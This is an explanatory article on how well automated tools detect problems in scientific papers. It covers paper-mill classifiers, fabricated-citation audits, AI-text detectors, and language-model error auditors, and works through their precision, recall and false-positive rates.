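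A paper's topic can mislead a program in a similar way. The program flagged about 22% of papers on gastric cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but under 2% in epidemiology. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) mapped millions of abstracts by the similarity of their wording and found that retracted papers cluster in a few areas, especially cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, a molecule that regulates genes. In one small area, 11.8% of the papers had been retracted. A program that learned to recognise microRNA papers would catch many fakes, but it would also flag the work of honest researchers in that field.

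There is some evidence that the program learned more than this. Earlier studies had found 873 cancer papers that described the wrong DNA or RNA sequences, or cell lines that were misidentified or could not be verified. The program flagged 72% of them, compared with 10% of cancer papers in general, although it had no information about these errors. But many of the 873 were about the same kinds of genes that mills write about, and Scancar and colleagues did not report the fairer comparison, with papers on those genes without such errors. They recommend checking a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand, which would be the most useful next test.

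The program probably recognises templates, given how well it did on papers from a second source. But the study can't separate that skill from recognising countries and topics, so a flag on a Chinese paper about a gene in gastric cancer is weaker evidence than the overall accuracy suggests. Three journals already run the program on submissions. Their editors never reject a manuscript on its result alone, and they don't tell authors about a flag, to keep mills from adapting.

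### Private email addresses and hospitals

Bernhard Sabel, a professor of medical psychology at the University of Magdeburg, used such characteristics openly. In late 2021, as editor of *Restorative Neurology and Neuroscience*, he began to suspect papers from Chinese hospitals whose authors gave private email addresses. He investigated by hand for more than a year and sent the authors a questionnaire. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once* reported that the journal then retracted 13 papers because their authors had not replied, could not explain the problems or had offered to withdraw them. Some authors later wrote to him that they had missed his emails.

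In May 2023 Sabel and his colleagues posted a preprint in which they checked more than 15,000 papers for similar signs and estimated that there were about 380,000 potential fakes a year. Their rule flagged any paper with both a private email address and a hospital affiliation. It caught 86% of known fakes, but also flagged 44% of papers presumed to be genuine. Heathers called the preprint's claims "wildly too overconfident", and Cabanac agreed. "That's not a detector, it's a coin flip," wrote the biologist Carl Bergstrom. He was exaggerating slightly, because a coin would flag fake and genuine papers equally often. But if 6% of papers were fake, only about one flag in nine would be right.

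A private email address has plenty of innocent explanations. A hospital may not give its doctors email accounts, or a doctor may expect to change jobs before readers write in. Sabel replied that he meant the rule to show editors which papers needed a closer look, and never to identify fakes with certainty. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't justify the estimate of 380,000, which came from multiplying the share of flagged papers by the world's output without correcting for wrong flags.

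The journal version, *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025), makes that correction and uses a new rule. A paper gets one point each for a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with no more than 200 publications, and a country on a list of seven that includes China, India and Iran. It loses a point if the institution has more than 1,000 publications or if there are more than 15 authors. The rule flags a paper that reaches three points. So a paper by a doctor with a private email address at a medium-sized hospital gets a flag if the hospital is in India but not if it is in Germany.

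Sabel and colleagues report that their rule caught 94% of fake papers and wrongly flagged 11.5% of genuine ones. It flagged 16.3% of a 2023 sample, from which they estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers, or about 107,800 a year, are fake. They also calculate that only about one in three flagged papers is fake. This claim is far more careful than the preprint's.

But the 11.5% depends on which papers they presumed to be genuine. For the preprint, they took these from the same journals as the fakes, and the simple rule flagged 44% of them. For the journal version, they took them from 2000 and 2010, when mills were less active, and the same rule flagged 1% and 8%. Papers from those years are more likely to be genuine, but probably fewer of their authors fitted the description. The false positive rate for genuine papers from 2023 may therefore be well above 11.5%. At 14%, the estimated share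 of fakes would fall to 2.9%, and at 16.3% it would be zero.

Recall may also be lower in practice. Sabel's indicators caught 96 of 98 papers that one paper mill had told him were its own, but that mill may not be typical. *How to fight fake papers* summarises a comparison of 12 proven fakes with 733 other articles in a pharmacology journal, which found hardly any difference in such details. *An extra pair of eyes* covers retractions in the same journal, where 18 of 31 corresponding authors had institutional email addresses. These numbers are small, and not every retracted paper comes from a mill, but they suggest that a mill can get past this rule by arranging a different email address, whereas an honest doctor can't easily change hospital or country.

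### Checking references

A reference checker tests whether a cited work exists, which is much easier to settle. It looks up each reference by title or identifier, a code that databases assign to a publication. If the record matches, the reference is fine. If the work exists but the year, journal or authors are wrong, someone has made an error. If the checker finds nothing, the work may be invented, or it may be a book, thesis or foreign article that the database doesn't include.

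Language models make this check more important because they invent references that look normal, with real researchers' names and plausible dates. Real and false details often appear together. In one editorial that Retraction Watch described in *'Give this paper a good review'*, at least nine of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, and some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

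The largest audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, and their colleagues examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the researchers checked the 97.1 million that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Their system worked in stages:

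1. It retrieved the publication that belonged to each identifier and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. A mismatch was only a candidate for further checks.
2. A program removed mismatches caused by errors in reading the file.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that seemed to be careless versions of real titles. "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", for example, probably referred to a real article with a much longer title.
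4. The system searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it. If one did, the reference simply had the wrong identifier.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers independently checked 500 sampled entries without knowing the system's answers, and the researchers estimated its precision at 91% from their judgements. The reviewers sometimes disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.71 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

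If 91% holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 97.1 million references checked were wrongly called fabricated, or fewer than four in a million. This low false-positive rate is why the audit could be fairly precise even though only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. A single check with 99% specificity would have produced nearly a million false positives. The later stages were effective because they used different evidence from the first, in particular three databases besides PubMed.

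The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. False positives are unlikely to explain the rise. If the 360 or so errors were spread evenly over the three years, they would inflate the small 2023 count proportionally more than the later counts, so the true increase would be steeper.

The rates are probably too low. The researchers did not measure recall, and they left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, where invented works may be more common. The audit included only open-access papers, so its results do not cover all of PubMed, as the title of Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) might suggest. An analysis by *Nature* suggested that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include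 invalid references generated by AI, according to NZ Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. That is far more than the Lancet audit found, but it covers a much larger literature and "invalid" is a looser category.

An author whose reference is flagged as invented can refute the flag by producing the cited work, which makes it much fairer than a flag for writing style. If nobody can find the work, the reference is almost certainly false, but this does not establish misconduct. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not distinguish paper mills and deliberate misconduct from careless use of a chatbot. A researcher who did every experiment as described may still have let a chatbot fill in the bibliography.

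### Machine-written text in a whole literature

Some authors leave plain evidence that a chatbot wrote part of their paper. By January 2025, Cabanac's screener had found more than 70 papers containing phrases such as "Regenerate Response", a ChatGPT button label copied along with the answer. These flags are almost always right, but they catch only authors who didn't proofread their text, so researchers have to use statistics to study chatbot use in other papers.

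Counting the words that language models overuse, most famously "delve", works well for estimating how much of a whole literature the models have affected. Suppose that 5% of abstracts contained at least one such word before chatbots existed, and 18% did afterwards. If nothing else had changed the way people write, models must have affected at least 13% of the abstracts. The true figure would be higher, since models don't use these words in every abstract. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications* (2025), and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

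The same word is much weaker evidence about one author. In the example, 5 of every 18 abstracts with a favourite word would have contained it anyway. Anyone who accused all 18 authors would be wrong about five of them, and would miss everyone whose chatbot used none of the listed words.

A related method estimates the total share of machine-written text instead of a minimum. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the presence of a word in place of a tool's flag. If a word appears in 2% of sentences written by people, 10% of those written by language models and 4% of those in a journal, the machine-written share is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 25%. Weixin Liang and colleagues used many words at once and estimated in 2025 that models had produced or substantially altered about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. Errors on individual sentences have little effect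 on such an estimate if the word frequencies for people and for models are right for the field.

### Accusing one author

Detectors for single texts commonly measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple sentences. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors called about 61% of these essays machine-written, but they were right about nearly all of a set of essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the 91 essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

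Those results are too old to describe the best current detectors, many of which are trained on large collections of paired human and machine-written texts. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). One of them, Pangram, could catch nearly all the machine-written text while keeping its false positive rate at or below 0.5%. The older open-source detector in the comparison did much worse. It is therefore no longer true in general that AI detectors don't work, though some that people still use don't.

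A detector's false positive rate matters a great deal to an accused author. Suppose 13.5% of abstracts are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them. If its false positive rate were 61%, as it was for the second-language writers in 2023, only 19% of its flags would be right, compared with 97% if the rate were 0.5%. Machine-written text is now common, so a good detector isn't hampered by the low base rate that makes fraud so hard to detect.

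But an overall false positive rate of 0.5% may hide a much higher rate for some people. For example, the rate could be 0.1% for nine authors in ten and about 4% for the tenth. Jabarian and Imas tested everyday writing such as news articles and reviews, so their results are weak evidence about methods sections by researchers who learned English as adults. Pangram's makers report a false positive rate well under 1% on essays by learners of English, which is encouraging, but they measured it themselves. The 91 essays from 2023 are too few to check that figure, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 3%.

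A journal can correct for such errors when it estimates how many of its authors use chatbots, but that correction can't show whether a particular author was wrongly flagged. The author usually can't rebut the flag either, because a detector gives a score based on thousands of small features of the text. A reference checker's flag is easier to check because it names a work that someone can look for. Earlier drafts or a file's editing history may help, if the author kept them.

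Even a correct flag may concern AI use that the journal allows. Several publishers let authors use AI for writing if they disclose it, and researchers who struggle with English have the most to gain. As detectors improve, they will correctly flag more papers in which a chatbot polished a scientist's account of a real experiment, but a paper whose experiment a chatbot made up could get the same score.

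## How often are language models right when they report an error?

The tools described so far each look for one kind of fault, but a language-model auditor reports mistakes of almost any kind, from a wrong sign in a proof to a missing control group. Measuring its precision therefore requires people who understand the papers. In two large checks of this kind, about 82% to 86% of the models' flags were correct. But an auditor usually raises several flags per paper, so most authors who receive a report can expect at least one flag to be wrong.

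### How an auditor works

The checker in *To Err Is Human*, a December 2025 study, has a typical design. It asks OpenAI's GPT-5 to list a paper's objective mistakes, such as an incorrect formula or a table that contradicts the text, and to ignore matters of judgement such as novelty. A second call to GPT-5, which may make some of the same errors as the first, rechecks each reported mistake and discards those that look like false alarms. It also marks some of the rest as serious, meaning that they could change a result or how readers interpret it. A smaller model sorts the reported mistakes by type, and another call suggests corrections. The whole process costs less than 50 cents a paper.

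Other auditors divide the work differently. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAIReview with other systems. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it detect when a symbol changes meaning several sections later. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built and tested Skepthical, which combines a language model with other tools. It uses algebra software to check equations, runs code to check numbers, and retrieves the cited papers to check whether they support what the author attributes to them.

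### A check of 2,500 machine-learning papers

*To Err Is Human* ran its checker on 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in two leading machine-learning conferences and one journal. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and flagged 2,481 of the papers, or 99.2%. More than half of the reported mistakes concerned mathematics.

The researchers took a random sample of 60 papers with at least one serious flag and divided the papers among themselves to check. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the confirmed mistakes were important. One proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that doesn't exist, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Another paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so GPT-5 must have learned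 the correct figure in training.

Most of the wrong flags came from unusual notation or errors in reading the PDF. One paper used the letter Z for a list of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the checker still reported a mistake, probably because other papers use Z for something else. In another paper, the conversion to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. In a third, it misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". The researchers could usually recognise a PDF error from the checker's explanation.

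If 83.2% of the flags were right across all 2,500 papers, about 1,960 of the roughly 11,650 flags were wrong. A paper with five flags would have a 60% chance of at least one being wrong (1 − 0.832^5). This assumes that wrong flags are independent, although a badly converted PDF can produce several at once.

The chance that all five flags are wrong is about one in 7,500, so the checker is almost certainly right that nearly all these papers contain some mistake. But since nearly every paper contains one, this gives readers no reason to distrust one paper more than another.

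The checker was less reliable at judging whether a mistake was serious, which matters more. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as serious and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The researchers considered the other 14 of the checker's 76 minor. The 76 also exclude any flags marked serious that were not mistakes at all. If such false flags were as common among flags marked serious as among flags in general, about 68% of the flags marked serious were both correct and serious. This figure is rough because the researchers also disagreed among themselves about severity.

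The 83.2% figure has two other weaknesses. The people who judged the flags had built the checker and could see its explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also sampled only the roughly 27% of papers that had a serious flag. Nobody checked the flags in the remaining papers, where precision could be higher or lower.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 67% of those in formulas to 54% of wrong cross-references. If the precision and recall figures both applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes, of which the checker found 3.9. This estimate depends on planted mistakes being as hard to find as real ones.

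The average number of flags per paper at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the researchers concluded that mistakes were becoming more common. The number still rose when they checked only the first ten pages of each paper, which ruled out longer appendices as the cause. But they did not measure precision separately for each year. If newer papers have denser notation that produces more false alarms, part of the increase does not reflect more mistakes.

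### Models that flag almost every paper

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, put a simpler question to three open models, which anyone can download and run. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each article contained "any clear errors" in its research methods, and Thelwall told them to leave out errors they were unsure about. The articles came from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities.

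Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes for between 97% and 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did so for 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 for 58% to 86% of the articles where it gave a usable answer. The results varied much more by model than by journal. Thelwall looked at 30 of the articles and found that some of the reported errors were wrong, some were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and two were plausible but too complex to settle.

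A flag from Gemma is almost no evidence of an error, because Gemma flagged 99% of the articles. Suppose that 10% of the articles had a clear error in their methods and that Gemma flagged all of them. It must then also have flagged about 99% of the sound articles, so a flag would raise the chance that an article has such an error from 10% to only 10.1%.

The GPT-5 checker flagged as large a share of papers, but it pointed to particular formulas and tables, and people confirmed most of what it reported. The share of papers a checker flags is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A checker that can't separate good papers from bad may still give an author a useful list of things to fix.

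### Scientists rate the criticisms

The best independent evidence on precision comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in fields they knew. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models given the same early version of each manuscript. The models could also read the supplementary files and computer code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

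The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, they rated its importance and the evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
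| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, although for GPT-5.2 the difference was only just statistically significant. None was clearly more accurate than the worst human reviewer. But when the models were right, their points were more often important, and GPT-5.2 did better than the best human on the combined measure.

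The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine each. Kim and colleagues describe this as a stricter test for the models. The limit may also have helped the models, because they could leave out doubtful criticisms. An auditor that lists everything it finds could be right less often.

The ratings also contain errors. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed on whether 14% of them were correct. If the two made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each misjudged about 8% of the criticisms. Random mistakes would make the gap between humans and models look smaller than it is. The AI reviews were also easy to recognise by their layout, so bias for or against AI could have made the gap look larger or smaller.

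The scientists in this study could rate a reviewer's criticism as correct even when it asked for a clearer description or further experiments instead of pointing out an error. The 86% therefore measures something broader than the 83.2% in *To Err Is Human*, and the two figures are close partly by coincidence.

### What the models get wrong

The scientists also left comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The criticism was accurate, but the scientist who rated it explained that teams at the physics laboratory CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it with a paper. Another 46 comments described demands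 that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

These criticisms often describe the paper accurately, but they aren't evidence of bad work. An editor from another field could easily think they are, because the facts in the flag would be correct.

In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model had reported something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the use of summaries. When a paper and its supporting files are too long for a model to process at once, it works from a summary, which may leave out the relevant passage. Authors can refute such a report by pointing to the passage, but a reader who hasn't studied the whole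 paper may believe it.

The models were better than people at tedious checks. The scientists praised them 45 times for noticing statistical and methodological problems, and 28 times for reading the submitted code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in a physics paper with the program meant to implement it, and found that the paper didn't make clear which of two versions the researchers had used. The scientist rating this was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

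### Agreement between models

An editor might run two or three models on a paper and trust the flags they share. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

The overlap figure for humans is fairly uncertain. The researchers had 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 and corrected for its errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula. In a test on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 96.8%, meaning it wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the pairs that didn't match. If only about 3% of pairs truly match, around half of the matches it reports are false, so the corrected human figure depends heavily on the exact specificity. The AI figure depends on it much less, so the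 models clearly overlap more than people.

Agreement between two models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who tend to notice different things. It is still some evidence, since the models may agree because the problem is real. The 21% includes both right and wrong criticisms, so it doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistake.

Flags are also almost as likely to be correct when human reviewers missed the problem. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had written, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the others.

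### Tests with planted errors

Experts take a long time to check flags. Putting known mistakes into papers and counting how many an auditor finds takes much less time, and several teams have done this.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used two models to rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 papers with one planted error each. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could flag ten passages per paper and 19.2% when it could flag three.

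Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 was the best combination, catching 71.6% of the errors, while six models together caught 83.3%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 did best with 71, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested twelve systems. Skepthical caught the most in astrophysics, 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most in machine learning, 81.1%.

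Xi and colleagues deliberately removed easy errors from *FLAWS*, so its lower score does not mean that GPT-5 is half as good as GPT-5.5. After planting an error, they asked the same model to find it and discarded the error if it succeeded. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had written survived all the filters up to that point. Litvak also had to start again with subtler errors because the models had found the first set too easily. Each score therefore depends on how hard the testers made the errors to find, and none measures the share of real mistakes an auditor would find in published papers.

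Some planted errors are not actually errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors, and five to be ambiguous. An auditor that correctly ignored the invalid ones would lose points. In *FLAWS*, human checkers accepted 110 of 118 planted errors.

The tests are more useful for showing which kinds of error the models miss. All seven errors that no system found in the psychology papers were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of how the researchers registered their plans in advance, and a statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems flagged this. A system can catch a wrong number by comparing it with others in the paper, but finding an omission requires knowledge of what the paper should contain.

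Small changes to formulas were also hard to find. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the errors in experimental design but only 47% of those in individual symbols and numbers. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the places where a paper misrepresented a work it cited, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical probably did better because it always retrieves the cited papers. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned more of the literature.

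Models also catch more errors when given more specific instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference papers and tested two older open models. The models caught 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the numbers and figures against each other. In the astrophysics test, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and 37% when given detailed instructions. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, found that planting flaws in a paper's logic did not significantly change the reviews written by several automatic systems. A favourable AI review is therefore poor evidence that a paper is free of errors, especially if nobody asked the model to look for them.

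### Why planted errors cannot give precision

A planted-error test measures recall because the testers know which errors they added. They don't know what else is wrong with the paper, so when an auditor flags a passage that nobody altered, the test doesn't show whether the auditor found a mistake in the original paper or raised a false alarm.

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Litvak states that the test did not measure false positives. If each catch corresponds to one comment, the other 441 comments were about something else, so precision could be anywhere from 14% (if all 441 were wrong) to 100% (if all were right).

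Ranking systems by these scores can reward false alarms. The systems that caught more planted errors generally made more comments, and a program that flagged every sentence would catch nearly every planted error except omissions. *FLAWS* limits this by letting a system flag only ten passages per paper, but it doesn't show whether the flagged passages without the planted error were sound.

Even if the original papers contained no errors, precision would depend on how many errors the testers added. Suppose an auditor finds 70% of planted errors and raises two false alarms per paper. If each paper had ten planted errors, the auditor would average seven correct flags and two false alarms per paper, a precision of 78%. If each had only one, its precision would be 26%.

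Zubeldia and colleagues tried to fill the gap by also running every system on the unaltered papers. An unaltered paper can contain real mistakes, so they had to judge whether each flag was correct. They used software for flags about numbers and mathematics, and panels of AI models for most others. They report that most systems had a false positive rate below 10%, and that flags about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. The rate appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, since they judged flags and not whole papers.

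A share below 10% would be better than the 17% in *To Err Is Human*, but the method was more lenient because it left out vague or debatable claims of error. The team used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge flags about mathematics, although Skepthical was one of the systems being tested. A person checked the judging process on only one paper.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27,587 comments that the public version of OpenAIReview had made on papers people uploaded. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge classified 109 of the disliked comments (38.5%) as false positives and 63 as correct points that the user had dismissed. The 38.5% can't be taken as the error rate for all comments, because users voted on only 2.5% of them and nobody checked whether the ones they liked were right.

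### Tests on real errors

Testers can avoid artificial errors by collecting real ones that authors have admitted in their papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built the best-known such collection, SPOT, from PubPeer discussions and withdrawn preprints. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers, each error serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction.

OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models, found 21.1% of the errors and had a precision of 6.1%. These scores are outdated because the models are from early 2025 or before, and newer systems, including Google's Paper Assistant Tool, have since been tested.

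The 6.1% also understated o3's precision at the time, because Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched an error on their list. The published figures imply that o3 made roughly 315 flags in each run, almost four per paper. Even if it had found all 91 listed errors with them, its precision would have been only 29%. Still, the low score was partly deserved. When experts examined the flags on a few of the papers, the only real mistake they found that was not on the list was a wrong unit. In a chemistry paper, o3 had wrongly reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, when one described the acid before mixing and the other the final mixture.

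Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, got better results from o3 than the SPOT study did. They used 245 withdrawn preprints and let each model report up to five problems per paper. The problems that o3 reported included the known error in 48.2% of the papers. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, whereas 27 of the 91 errors in SPOT were duplicated images, none of which o3 found. The results probably differ more because of the errors the two studies chose than because of the model.

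Both collections contain only mistakes that someone had already noticed and the authors had admitted, so results on them may overstate how well an auditor finds mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### When a model judges the flags

Expert time is expensive, so many studies use one language model to judge whether another's flags are right. The results can then depend heavily on which model is the judge. Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge the problems that o3 reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 55% of them, and o3 accepted 37%. They counted a problem as real only if both models accepted it, which gave an estimated precision of 29.5%. They had no expert ratings to show which judge was more accurate.

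Kim and colleagues compared their AI judges with expert ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 88% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists rated about 85% of all the criticisms correct, so a judge that accepted every criticism would have agreed with them nearly as often.

In the same study, the scientists found that 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported. When the researchers used an AI judge to apply the same standard to GPT-5.2's criticisms of nearly the same papers, the figure was 89%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 53% from the scientists and 75% from the AI judge. The AI judge put GPT-5.4 at 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 71%, but these figures can't be compared with the scientists' ratings, because the AI judge rated the earlier models much higher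 than the scientists did. A precision above 90% measured by an AI judge may be no better than a precision of 60% measured by experts.

None of these studies tested a model released since September 2026. Newer models may well find more errors, but a newer version does not always do better. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 planted errors, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. Opus 4.8 also made about a quarter fewer comments, but people would have to check them to tell whether it raised fewer false alarms or simply reported less.

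## What happened when language models audited real literatures?

The studies that measured an auditor's precision had experts decide which flags were right. People who run an auditor over thousands of papers rarely have enough experts for that, so they must choose what to do with unchecked flags. The audits that went best reported mistakes that an author or a specialist could confirm quickly, while the audits that caused the most trouble published long lists of unconfirmed flags.

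### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

The software engineer Steve Newman founded the Black Spatula Project after the multiplication error in the black plastic paper became news. By March 2025, when *Nature* reported on it, the project had used language models to check about 500 papers for errors. Its eight or so active developers wrote to the papers' authors about the flags instead of publishing them. They estimated that about 10% of the flags were wrong. Someone who knew the subject had to check each flag, and Newman said finding those people was the project's main bottleneck.

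YesNoError, which the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht founded soon afterwards, worked on a much larger scale, going through more than 37,000 papers in two months. It raised money through its own cryptocurrency. At *Nature*'s figure of 15 cents to a few dollars a paper, the checks would have cost at least $5,500. YesNoError's website publicly listed the flagged papers, many of them before anyone had checked the flags. Hartgerink had done much the same with statcheck's reports in 2016, but a statcheck flag at least comes with a recalculated p-value.

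Two checks of YesNoError's flags gave very different results. Schlicht's team wrote to authors about roughly 100 mathematical errors flagged in the first 10,000 papers. About 90% replied, and all but one agreed the mistake was real. Nick Brown, one of the inventors of the GRIM test, looked at 40 flagged papers on the website and found 14 false positives. Some of these came from the model reporting that a figure was missing when it was in the paper. Brown said most of the problems the tool found were writing issues.

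Both results may be accurate. Schlicht's team asked only about mathematical errors, which are easier for a model to identify correctly and for an author to confirm, while Brown looked at whatever the site had flagged. His sample is small. With 14 of 40 flags wrong, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%, but even 21% is far higher than one in 90. A tool's operators could truthfully report a precision of 99% or 65%, depending on which flags they chose to check.

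### The astrophysics audit of November 2026

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. A website listed each one. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at the NSF-Simons Institute for Cosmic Origins, thought the goal was good but the analysis was not. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argued that many of the 872 were the model's mistakes rather than the astronomers', and that people were now spending their time correcting the AI.

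Part of the dispute concerns the size of the audit. Handmer's post said that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. The audit of those 50,269 papers was a shallow check for paper-mill language, passages shared with other papers, retractions, and leftover chatbot text or notes such as "TODO", and it found very little wrong. The project closely examined only the 200 most-cited papers and another 459 that it added later. All 872 errors came from these 659 papers.

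The model flagged 1.3 major errors for every paper it examined closely, but a reader who saw only the announcement could easily conclude that it had found one for every 58 papers it read. The higher rate doesn't describe astrophysics as a whole, because the first 200 papers were chosen for their citations. It should also have made people cautious, because if the flags are right, the closely examined papers average more than one major error each, in a group that includes the field's most-cited work. That would be astonishing unless "major" is defined very broadly.

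Durrett asked a colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers he knew. The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the share of its gas that is heavier than helium. Astronomers estimate metallicity from a galaxy's light with a conversion formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. Ma and colleagues had compared simulated galaxies with observations from different periods of cosmic history and reported that the two agreed. According to the audit, the agreement depended on using different calibrations for different periods.

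Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but the paper had evidence for the claim, and he did not consider it an error. He found the audit's corrected version barely readable. It also gave too much weight to one calibration, PP04, although astronomers generally avoid relying on a single calibration because each is uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that criticise Ma and colleagues' claim, so he had no obvious reason to protect it. He thought scientists can disagree with a paper's conclusion without the paper containing a mistake.

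Torrey also examined the fourth entry, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating exploding stars. A simulation of a whole galaxy is too coarse to follow the early stages of an explosion, so the program gives the explosion's momentum to the neighbouring parcels of gas and increases each parcel's share to make up for the missing stages. Momentum in opposite directions should balance, and the paper claims that its method conserves momentum exactly. According to the audit, the program upsets this balance because it calculates the increase separately for each neighbour. For instance, if two opposite neighbours start with 10 units each, and the program multiplies one share by 3 and the other by 2, they end up with 30 and 20 units, which leaves 10 units unbalanced.

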